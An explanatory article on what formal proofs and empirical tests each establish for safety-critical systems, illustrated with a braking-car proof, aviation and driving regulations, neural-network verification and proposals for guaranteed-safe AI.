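# Formal verification and empirical validation when a safety property cannot be stated formally

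## What do formal verification and empirical validation each establish?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Empirical validation uses tests, simulations, trials and field data to judge whether a system does what people need from it. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and other machines that can hurt people rely on both.

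Some safety requirements, such as "the car recognises pedestrians" or "the pilot needs no exceptional skill", cannot be formally verified because nobody can write them as a formula. Engineers test them instead. But tests normally run with the sensors working as designed, so they give little information about a car whose speed sensor has failed or is controlled by an attacker. A proof can sometimes partly fill this gap by showing that a corrupted sensor does not affect whether the requirement is met, even though the requirement itself remains unstated and unproved. A car that must stop before an obstacle illustrates what ordinary proofs and tests establish, which helps in judging what such a proof is worth.

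### A car that must stop

*Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) takes its running example, a car driving in a straight line towards an obstacle, from a textbook by the computer scientist André Platzer. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls something physical.) The car's state consists of its distance d to the obstacle, its velocity v towards it, its acceleration a, and the time t since the controller last ran.

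The controller is the software, which acts in discrete steps. At each step it sets the acceleration a to either A, which speeds the car up, or −B, which brakes. The physical part, called the plant, follows the differential equations d′ = −v, v′ = a and t′ = 1, where the prime means "rate of change". The distance d shrinks at rate v, the velocity v changes at rate a, and t tracks elapsed time. The plant runs for at most ε seconds before the controller acts again, and the velocity never drops below zero because this car does not reverse. Controller and plant alternate any number of times.

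The safety property is d > 0, where d is the car's distance to the obstacle. This is a postcondition, a condition that must hold at the end of a run. No controller can guarantee it from every starting point, so the claim also needs a precondition, which here is 2Bd > v². A car that brakes at a constant rate B from velocity v travels v²/(2B) before it stops, and the precondition requires d to be greater than that distance. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking of 5 m/s², d must exceed 400/10 = 40 metres. The full claim is that if the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds after every possible run.

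The controller may brake whenever it likes, but it may accelerate only when there is room to do so for a whole cycle and still stop afterwards:

2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε)

Suppose A is 2 m/s² and the controller runs ten times a second. Accelerating for a tenth of a second, the car covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s. It then needs another 40.8 metres to stop, so it may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 42.8 metres away. If the controller runs once a second, the required distance rises to 69.4 metres.

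The proof uses the quantity 2Bd − v². While the car brakes, this quantity stays constant because both terms shrink at the same rate. While the car accelerates, it falls by at most (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε) per cycle, which is exactly the margin that the controller's rule requires in advance. So if the quantity is positive before a cycle, it is positive afterward, and by induction it stays positive after any number of cycles. Since v² is never negative, d must then be positive too. A condition that stays true after each cycle in this way is called a *loop invariant*, and finding one is often the hard part of the work.

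Xiang and colleagues write the model as a hybrid program, meaning a program that joins a controller's discrete steps to differential equations for the physical world. The notation has only a few pieces:

| Notation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := θ` | Set x to the value of θ |
| `x := *` | Set x to any real number at all |
| `?φ` | Go on if φ is true; otherwise throw this run away |
| `α ; β` | Run α, then β |
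| `α ∪ β` | Run either α or β |
| `α*` | Repeat α zero or more times |
| `x′ = θ & φ` | Let x follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as φ stays true |

Platzer's differential dynamic logic is a language for claims about such programs. Its central formula, `[α]φ`, is true when φ holds after every possible run of α. The claim about the car becomes `pre → [(ctrl ; plant)*] post`, and KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can check a proof of it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this approach to neural control of cars on a highway.

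No number of test drives could cover every case that the proof covers. The model does not fix when the car accelerates and when it brakes, so the proof holds for any driving style that obeys the rule. The plant may also stop at any moment up to ε, so the proof holds during each cycle as well as at its end.

### What a proof needs

The stopping proof required a property that someone could write down, a model of the world, and a proof method that could handle both. Any one of these can be missing even when the others are available. Fulton (2017) writes in *KeYmaera X*, a tutorial on the prover, that the tool provides strong evidence of safety but that users must supply the model and sometimes help with the proof.

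Sometimes formal verification falls short because proof methods are too weak. In 2021, Xiang and colleagues described proofs about flight-stabilisation systems like the one on the Boeing 737 MAX as an open challenge because the aircraft's dynamics are so complicated. Better provers can help with this, but they still need a formally stated property to prove. Xiang and colleagues also note that many systems need empirical checking because nobody can state their correctness in a formal language.

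A bad model is hard to notice because the proof may still succeed. In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) proved an obviously faulty braking controller safe in KeYmaera X. The controller checks only that the car will not reach the obstacle during the next cycle, and ignores the distance the car needs to stop after that.

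Their model also makes a seemingly harmless assumption that an obstacle never appears closer than the car's braking distance. No controller could be safe without some such assumption, since an obstacle could appear right in front of the bumper. But the model picks a new obstacle position at every cycle, applying the assumption afresh each time. Suppose the car is at a standstill one metre from an obstacle, with a cycle of one second, a top acceleration of 2 m/s² and assumed braking of 3 m/s². Even at full acceleration the car would travel only one metre in that cycle, so the controller lets it accelerate. If it accelerates at 1.8 m/s², it ends the cycle 0.1 metres from the obstacle, moving at 1.8 m/s, and needs 0.54 metres to stop.

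On a road, a moving car would hit an obstacle that stays put 0.1 metres ahead. In the model, an obstacle that close violates the assumption, so the proof excludes the runs in which it stays put. The theorem is true, but it covers only the runs in which the obstacle has moved away.

Selvaraj and colleagues also built a model with the opposite fault, in which the assumptions about the rest of the car are so strict that the car stops in time whatever the safety controller does. The proof succeeds but establishes nothing about the controller. Deleting the controller from the model and checking whether the proof still works exposes this fault. For the retreating obstacle, they require a loop invariant strong enough that the obstacle can always stay where it is. The proof of the faulty controller then fails, while the proof of a corrected controller, whose check includes the braking distance, succeeds.

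Xiang and colleagues' car example avoids both problems. Nothing in their program moves the obstacle, and a controller that accelerated without checking the distance would hit it.

### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

Requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system must do, has a general scheme for this dependence on assumptions. The software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed it in the 1990s. According to Zave, the work began with Jackson's ideas and matured into their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering".

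Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement R is a condition on the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about. An environment assertion E is a condition on the world that holds whatever the machine does. A specification S is a condition on the machine's behaviour at its interface, where it shares events and states with the world. The three must stand in this relation:

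E, S ⊢ R

In words, R must follow from E and S by logic alone, with no further knowledge of the world.

In Jackson's lift example, the passengers want the car to stop at their floor, but the software has no direct access to the car's position. It can switch a motor on and off and read a sensor in the shaft, and facts about the equipment connect these to the car's position. A floor's sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car coasts a further 8 inches after the motor stops. If the specification is to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car coast 14 inches, the software still meets its specification, but the car stops nearly six inches above the floor because E, the set of assumptions about the equipment, is wrong.

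For the braking car, R is d > 0 and S is the rule about when to accelerate. E contains everything else, including the differential equations, the braking rate B, and the guarantee that the controller runs at least every ε seconds. E also contains an unstated assumption that the speed sensor is always right, because the simple model uses v for both the car's actual velocity and the number in the controller's memory. If an attacker can set the sensor's reading, this assumption is false and the proof no longer applies to the car.

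The scheme also helps show where the difficulty with unstatable requirements lies. Jackson sees no fundamental obstacle to a formal specification, because engineers have built the computer's interface to be unambiguous, so that a key was either struck or not. Requirements are about the world outside the computer, where formal statement can fail because events can be open to argument. People can disagree, for example, about whether one car "hit" another. Jackson lists an easy-to-learn operator interface among the things people call requirements, but he says his narrow sense of the word probably excludes it.

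### Two questions, and what a test is evidence of

Engineers often distinguish verification from validation with two questions that *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits to the software engineer Barry Boehm (1984). The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?"

According to NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation shows that it serves its purpose in the environment where people will use it. Either may rely on a test, an analysis, an inspection or a demonstration, so the same test could count towards both. Formal verification is much narrower than verification in NASA's sense, because only a proof counts.

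The braking car shows why we still need to ask the second question after a proof. A car that never moves satisfies d > 0. So does a car that always stops one centimetre short of a pedestrian, which few passengers would accept. Platzer's lecture slides, *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, list what can still be wrong once a proof is complete. The proved property may not be the one that matters, or the precondition may be so strict that nobody could ever switch the system on. The actual software may also differ from the controller in the model, and the actual physics may differ from the equations.

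Validation also has to address the last two, by checking whether the real system fits the model, a question that *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) makes precise. A proof applies to the real system only as far as that fit holds. The figure of 40 metres assumed braking of 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces that to 3 m/s², the car needs almost 67 metres, and the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the car on the road. Someone therefore has to measure B. *ModelPlex* keeps checking the fit during operation, using a monitor that compares the system's behaviour with the model and triggers a safe fallback action when the two differ.

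A test is a run of the real system from one starting state under one set of conditions. If engineers drive the car at an obstacle at 20 m/s from 45 metres and it stops, the result is evidence about these brakes and this software on this road surface, including everything the proof had to assume. If the car fails to stop even once, the general claim is false for the car as built. Success supports the general claim much more weakly, because rare failures can take an enormous number of runs to show up and a result bears on other runs only so far as they resemble the ones tested. This is why Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation to systems engineers, define validation of a product by its operation with representative operators in a representative environment.

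Unlike proofs, tests put the system in contact with the real world and don't require a formula. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in the language of real arithmetic, but a person who watches the video can tell whether the car missed one. A test pilot can report that a landing took unusual skill without defining skill. Testing requires only somebody who can recognise success or failure in the particular case, and for such requirements it usually provides the only direct evidence available. That evidence concerns the system as it was when it was tested. If the speed sensor gave the true speed on every trial run, the trials are evidence about a car with a working speed sensor.

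## Why can some safety properties not be stated formally?

Engineers may be unable to formally verify a requirement for any of four reasons, which people often confuse. The requirement may use a concept, such as "pedestrian", that nobody can define in terms of what the machine senses. It may set a standard that only human judgement can apply, such as "exceptional skill". It may be easy to write down, but the machine's surroundings may be too varied to model. Or engineers may have both a formal property and a model, but the proof may be too hard for current tools.

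Only undefined concepts and human standards prevent a requirement from being stated formally. Despite the other two obstacles, the requirement can be written as a formula, and better models or provers may eventually make a proof possible.

### Concepts with no definition in pixels

A camera produces a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. To state "the car recognises pedestrians" as a property of the recognition software, engineers would need a formula that is true of every grid showing a pedestrian and false of every other grid.

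Suppose developers define a pedestrian as "an upright shape on two legs, between one and two metres tall". This excludes toddlers, wheelchair users and anyone whose lower half is behind a parked car, and it includes statues. Developers can patch the rule, but "leg" has no definition in pixels either. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) cite evidence that rules can only partly specify human categories like this one, and that examples have to supply the rest. This is also why developers train such software on examples instead of programming it from a specification.

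Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) argue in *CAMUS* that formally specifying pedestrian recognition is close to circular. The property would have to begin "for every image that contains pedestrians", and defining that set of images requires a faultless way of finding pedestrians in pixels, which would itself be the recogniser. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues more generally that if we could say what correctness means for a neural network, we probably would not need the network.

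This argument has a gap, because a definition can be short even when nobody can compute it. A few lines define a winning position in chess exactly, yet no computer can decide for every position whether it is winning. A short definition of "pedestrian" could therefore exist in principle, but nobody has found one, which is a better reason for pessimism. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) think that a specification may be impossible where the task amounts to a version of the Turing test, in which the machine succeeds only if it matches a human.

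The lack of a specification makes testing harder too. Salay and Czarnecki went through the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and calculated what share engineers could still use:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
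| No specification, but engineers can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

For example, a method that derives test cases from written requirements has nothing to work from when there are none.

Recent work has mostly avoided the problem. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), specifying what a network should do with images or text is often impractical "if not impossible", and the field still concentrates on local robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the output. Even local robustness requires some idea of which inputs matter, since most grids of pixels are noise. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that there is usually no precise definition of a realistic input either. Researchers commonly use a small region around each training example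 instead.

### Standards that people have to judge

American rules for large airliners contain a requirement that is hard to formalise for a different reason. Section 25.143 of *Airworthiness Standards* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires that a pilot be able to move smoothly from one flight condition to another "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength", even if an engine suddenly fails. This wording was in force in June 2026.

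The regulators set numerical limits for strength, but the section has none for skill or alertness. During the tests, a brief push or pull on the control wheel to raise or lower the nose may take at most 75 pounds of force with two hands, or 50 with one. The limit for the rudder pedals is 150 pounds, and the limit for a pitch force that the pilot has to hold for a long time is 10 pounds. Anyone could write these limits as inequalities.

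A neighbouring rule, section 25.145, mixes measurable quantities with a judgement about skill in one sentence. When the pilot of a propeller aircraft starts to retract the flaps in level flight at 1.08 times a reference stall speed, it must be possible to avoid losing altitude "without exceptional piloting skill". Speed, flap position and altitude can all be variables in a hybrid program, but there is no obvious way to make skill one. Regulators still use the phrase, which appears in a July 2025 rule for light-sport aircraft reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Control and maneuverability*.

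Even with a perfect record of the aircraft's motion and the pilot's actions, somebody would still have to decide whether the flying was exceptional. The answer depends on what ordinary pilots can do, which changes with their training.

One could invent a definition, such as "at least 95 of 100 randomly chosen airline pilots complete the manoeuvre". This is precise, but checking it requires either a trial with pilots or a mathematical model of pilots good enough to replace the trial. Somebody also has to choose the number 95. If the other five pilots crashed, few people would say that the aircraft met the original requirement, so the definition would have unintentionally changed the requirement.

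Driving rules have the same difficulty. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a page on government research, describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human drivers. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving also refers to a competent and careful human driver.

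In 2025 the British government asked the public and industry what the phrase means. *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on a draft statement of safety principles, reports that no clear definition emerged. People named behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and driving smoothly, and the government built ten draft principles around them. One is that vehicles should predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively, with action that is "contextually appropriate". The principles split one large judgement into several smaller ones, which helps an examiner, but they still don't give a theorem prover a formal property to prove.

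The Dutch vehicle authority gives a more definite definition of a careful and competent driver: one with the proficiency needed to enter the training programme for driving examiners. But this definition refers to people whom others have already judged to be good drivers.

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. That would be a precise property, but the government objected to it on practical grounds. Early deployments are too small to yield statistically significant results, a fair benchmark is hard to set, and collision figures are available only after the vehicle is on the road. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

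A requirement that a general-purpose AI system should cause no harm is another standard of this kind.

### Surroundings that nobody can model

"The car never touches another object" is easy to state: the distance to every object must stay above zero. A proof also needs a description of what the other objects can do. The braking car had a single, stationary obstacle. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the variables that matter for a car in rush-hour traffic, let alone describe how they behave.

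Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that the problem remains even on motorways, which are simpler. Designers have to write down the conditions in which a car must cope, which means deciding what is relevant. They might reasonably leave out cyclists, who are not allowed on motorways, but sooner or later a cyclist will turn up on one. Marko and colleagues conclude that any finite description has to leave things out, and that every such choice is wrong somewhere because anything physically possible can happen.

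A modeller could try to be safe by allowing every possible behaviour of the environment. Suppose a lorry in the next lane is one metre away and may swerve at any moment with a sideways speed of 2 m/s. It can hit the car within half a second, which no braking rule will reliably prevent. The prover will correctly report that the safety property is false, as it would for any car on any road with lorries. If the modeller rules out swerving, the proof may succeed, but it covers only roads where lorries stay in their lanes. Seshia and colleagues warn that very permissive models produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

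An undefined concept can also reappear as a modelling problem. If the designers give the controller a list of detected pedestrians and their distances, its rules don't need to refer to pixels, and its specification is formal. But the proof has to assume that the list is correct, and proving that assumption would require a model of how streets full of people turn into images. In Jackson's terms, the problem has moved from the specification S to the assumptions E about the world.

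### Proofs that are out of reach

The requirement that an aircraft not fly into the ground can be stated as simply as "height stays above zero", and engineers have had good equations of flight for decades, but the property is hard to prove. The braking car's proof relied on one short expression, 2Bd − v², that never falls below zero. A comparably simple invariant is much harder to find for an aircraft, because its aerodynamic forces depend on its speed, its angle to the air and its control surfaces all at once.

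In 2021, Xiang and colleagues described proofs about aircraft stabilisation as an open challenge, citing a 2018 set of verification problems based on automatic ground-collision avoidance for the F-16 fighter. They thought that even with a high-fidelity model, a proof for the 737 MAX's flight-control function would need advances in reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach.

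Neural networks pose a similar difficulty because checking their properties is NP-hard in general, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that people have still built solvers that work on useful cases. Proof tools keep improving, so a 2021 judgement about what they cannot do may become outdated.

### What attempts at formalisation capture

When engineers cannot formalise all of a safety requirement, they usually formalise what they can. How much this achieves depends on which part they formalise, and that part differs a lot across four well-known attempts.

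**Hand-written properties for ACAS Xu.** ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In its neural-network version, the networks take in the distance and direction of another aircraft, its relative heading and both aircraft's speeds, then score five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn.

In 2017 the computer scientist Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tested them with a specialised solver. One property says that a network must not give "clear of conflict" as its best advice when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft at high speed. The conditions are all inequalities between numbers, so a single proof covers infinitely many encounters. They proved this property for nearly all of the system's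 45 networks.

The property rules out one obvious blunder. A network could satisfy it and still recommend a turn into the other aircraft's path. The property does not apply when the other aircraft is 2,000 feet away, and it covers only a single piece of advice, not the flight that follows. Girard-Satabin and colleagues add that these networks avoid the problem of perception completely, because they receive the position of the other aircraft as numbers.

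**Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.** Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed these rules in 2017 to turn careful driving into mathematics. The best known gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2c)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at its maximum rate c. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. When the front car is stationary, the formula gives exactly the braking car's rule for when it may accelerate.

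If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of one second, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the rear car must stay at least 44.4 metres behind. If the front car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the distance rises to 49.4 metres. The formula does not determine which braking rate a careful driver should assume. Someone has to choose the values, and that choice involves much of the human judgement in the word "careful".

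Other rules in the scheme cover cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility. Together, the rules capture much of what it means not to cause a crash. They assume the positions and speeds of other road users are known, so they do not help with recognising pedestrians. They also miss some of what people mean by careful driving. A good driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down because a child may be running after it, but a rule about distances to visible objects does not require this.

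**Specification through a simulator.** CAMUS, the framework of Girard-Satabin and colleagues, is aimed directly at the pedestrian problem. A driving simulator starts from a description of a scene, s, which lists such things as the number of pedestrians, their positions and the weather. It turns this into an image, g(s). The perception software p then has to recover the description from the image. Perfect perception means that for every scene s:

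p(g(s)) = s

A weaker version allows an error up to some tolerance, or requires only the parts of s that matter, such as the number and positions of the pedestrians. Either way, nobody has to define "pedestrian" in pixels, because the simulator already contains a procedure for drawing one. A proof would cover every scene the simulator could produce, including those absent from training and testing.

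This leaves out the difference between simulated and real pedestrians. If the simulator has no people with umbrellas, the theorem does not apply to them. The proof also requires writing the simulator in logical form, which the 2019 paper left for future work.

Its much simpler example used black-and-white images in which each obstacle is one white pixel, and a network that must signal a change of direction whenever a white pixel appears in the bottom half. Even at nine by nine pixels there are 2⁸¹ such images, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so a proof would cover far more of them than any test could. But "obstacle" has an exact definition in this example, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge, so the example does not test their idea on the kind of concept they designed it for. They deferred their experimental results to a later version.

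Newer work often replaces the simulator with a trained network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes specifications that contain generative networks, which produce realistic changes to an input that no simple formula describes. The guarantee is then only as good as the network. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), one safety rule is that the controller always predicts a right turn if the image "indicates" a right turn. The formal version bounds the numbers that encode the image, so the theorem matches the English rule only if those bounds correspond to images that indicate a right turn.

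Similarly, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses written prompts to specify a change in an image, then certifies the range of that change over which the model's prediction stays the same. It allows for the mismatch between words and pictures, but warns against treating the results as guarantees for safety-critical use.

Litton, Drusinsky and Michael (2024), in *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*, replace the written property with a classifier trained to tell correct behaviour from incorrect. Engineers can run the classifier on every new case, but it can be wrong, and checking it takes more testing.

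A training set, which people sometimes treat as the specification, doesn't define the right answer for images outside it. It can be written as a formula that gives the answer, "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", for each of a million images. But a lookup table of those answers would satisfy the formula and still be useless on the road, where the images are new.

This is why Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea. A useful specification covers cases that nobody has listed, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set is finite and may not be representative. It may contain few dangerous situations, because these are rare, and the world may change after the data is collected. It does, however, capture human judgement about particular cases, which the other three approaches mostly lack.

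### When a partial specification is enough

Seshia and colleagues answer much of this by suggesting that formally specifying a learned component "may be unnecessary", because engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole system instead. For a self-driving car, they propose a minimum distance from any object while the car is moving, which can be stated without mentioning pedestrians, pixels or machine learning.

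The reply works because the written property is *stronger* than the unwritten one. Every pedestrian is an object, so a car that never touches any object never touches a pedestrian, even if we cannot define "pedestrian". But the car must then also avoid things that do not matter. Braking hard for a plastic bag on a motorway is dangerous, and a careful driver treats a child at the kerb differently from a post. If the designers want the car to make such distinctions, they again need the concept of a pedestrian.

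Many partial specifications are weaker than the real requirement. An aircraft could meet every force limit in section 25.143 and still need a test pilot's reflexes to fly. A network could pass all ten ACAS Xu properties and give bad advice in situations they don't cover. Such properties are still worth checking because a violation reveals a real fault, possibly before anyone gets hurt. But proving that they hold doesn't show that the system meets the real requirement.

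A third possibility is to prove that the system is safe if the learned component meets a stated condition, which engineers call a contract. At 20 m/s, the braking car whose controller runs ten times a second may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 42.8 metres away. Its controller will therefore choose correctly at that speed if the perception software reports the right distance to every pedestrian ahead within that distance. "Pedestrian" is still undefined, but the proof narrows a vague question about safety to whether the software reports those distances correctly, which people can investigate by comparing them with measured distances.

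Perception software sometimes breaks its contract, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) observes that contracts cannot show how safe the system is when this happens. If the software misses one pedestrian in 100,000, the proof does not give the probability of a collision. An alternative is to model the errors as probabilities and fit the model to test data. But *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) warns that a fitted model may understate the errors, in which case the verifier can approve an unsafe system.

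A partial specification is enough when meeting it guarantees the real requirement and the system can still do its job. Stopping for every solid object at low speed may well meet both conditions. For piloting skill, it is hard to think of any formula about the aircraft alone that would guarantee the requirement, so test pilots still have to fly the manoeuvres and give their opinion.

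## Does automated proof remove the need for empirical validation?

Automated proof does not remove the need for empirical validation. It mainly reduces one of the four obstacles to formal verification, the difficulty of finding a proof. People still have to decide what to prove, and they still have to check that the model matches the world.

### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of very hard theorems. They can also formally verify ordinary software, which used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated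 inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof by fixed rules. It can check 180 million lines of proof, which nobody could read, so people can rely on a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

Some security properties suit automated proof because they mean the same thing in every program. For example, no program should read past the end of a list. Other rules depend on the program's purpose and often remain implicit. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with violations of these implicit rules, which rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Online shop software that refunds the same purchase twice does not crash. It is faulty only because the owner wants to give one refund per purchase, and a prover cannot check that rule until somebody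 states it.

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, described having Claude Opus 5.5 restate a software kit in formal languages, which took a couple of short prompts and led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run does not establish that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. They conclude that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Their employer sells verification services and benefits if people believe this, but the argument holds regardless. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes a similar point about TLA+, a language for describing systems as sequences of states. "At most one traffic light is green" is easy to state in TLA+, but the language cannot express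 some other properties.

A better prover might find the invariant that engineers lack for aircraft stabilisation, but it cannot help with pedestrian recognition, where the safety property cannot be stated formally. Automated proof could also produce more proofs that rest on false assumptions. Selvaraj and colleagues' faulty braking controller was proved safe because the model allowed obstacles to move away from the car. An AI that tries out assumptions until a proof succeeds could produce many more theorems like this, all of which a proof checker would accept.

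### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for basing AI safety on proof comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
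- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not

For the braking car, the differential equations are the world model, d > 0 is the specification, and KeYmaera X is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to extend this scheme to AI systems that talk to people, write software and do research.

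They acknowledge that the specification would be hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

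Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would provide. At level 1, human judges assess the system by intuition. Level 3 consists of hand-written formulas for limited properties, like those for ACAS Xu, while level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation. At level 4, a logical formula can contain a human concept such as "pedestrian", and a neural network decides what the word applies to. The obvious way to assess how well the network applies the concept is to test it on examples.

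The world model raises similar problems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. Nobody can predict human behaviour exactly, so they suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every one. But somebody has to choose that set, which is as difficult as deciding whether the model should allow the lorry in the next lane to swerve.

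They also give a simple calculation for an imperfect model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand and n is 1,000, the guarantee is only about 37%. To reach 99% over the same number of steps, ε must be about one in 100,000. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it through empirical validation, by comparing the model with the world.

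Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an assumption is easier to criticise and test once someone has written it down, but people still have to test it.

### What the British programme has done so far

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, funds this approach through a programme that Dalrymple designed and first directed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

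ARIA had originally planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

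In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027.

Its results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theoretical projects on languages for world models, specifications and proofs, some of which have already closed. In November 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. ARIA still describes demonstrating guaranteed AI in a critical domain as a goal.

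ARIA chose cybersecurity mainly because the need is urgent. Engineers in that field can also often write down what they want and model the system precisely, which makes formal verification easier there than for a chatbot or a busy street. Even in cybersecurity, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

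Other people in AI security also have fairly narrow uses of proof in mind. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work by importance. Formal verification of security properties came ninth, and was described as provable mechanisms that stop specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission.

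### Objections, and the case for designing systems to be verified

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, criticises several hopes for proof in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One criticism is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the proof but make its conclusions irrelevant. This objection may weaken as provers improve. Developers can also sometimes avoid it by verifying what the AI produces, such as software, rather than the AI itself.

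Hatfield-Dodds's objection to world models does not depend on how strong provers are. Even after a proof relative to a world model, somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

The talk's example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so they could not write the model that such a proof needs, and a faster prover would not supply that knowledge.

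Software has a version of this problem. Engineers need a model of a program and the computer it runs on to prove that the program keeps its own data secret. To prove that the program never damages any other computer on the internet, they would also need a model of all those computers, including flaws nobody has found.

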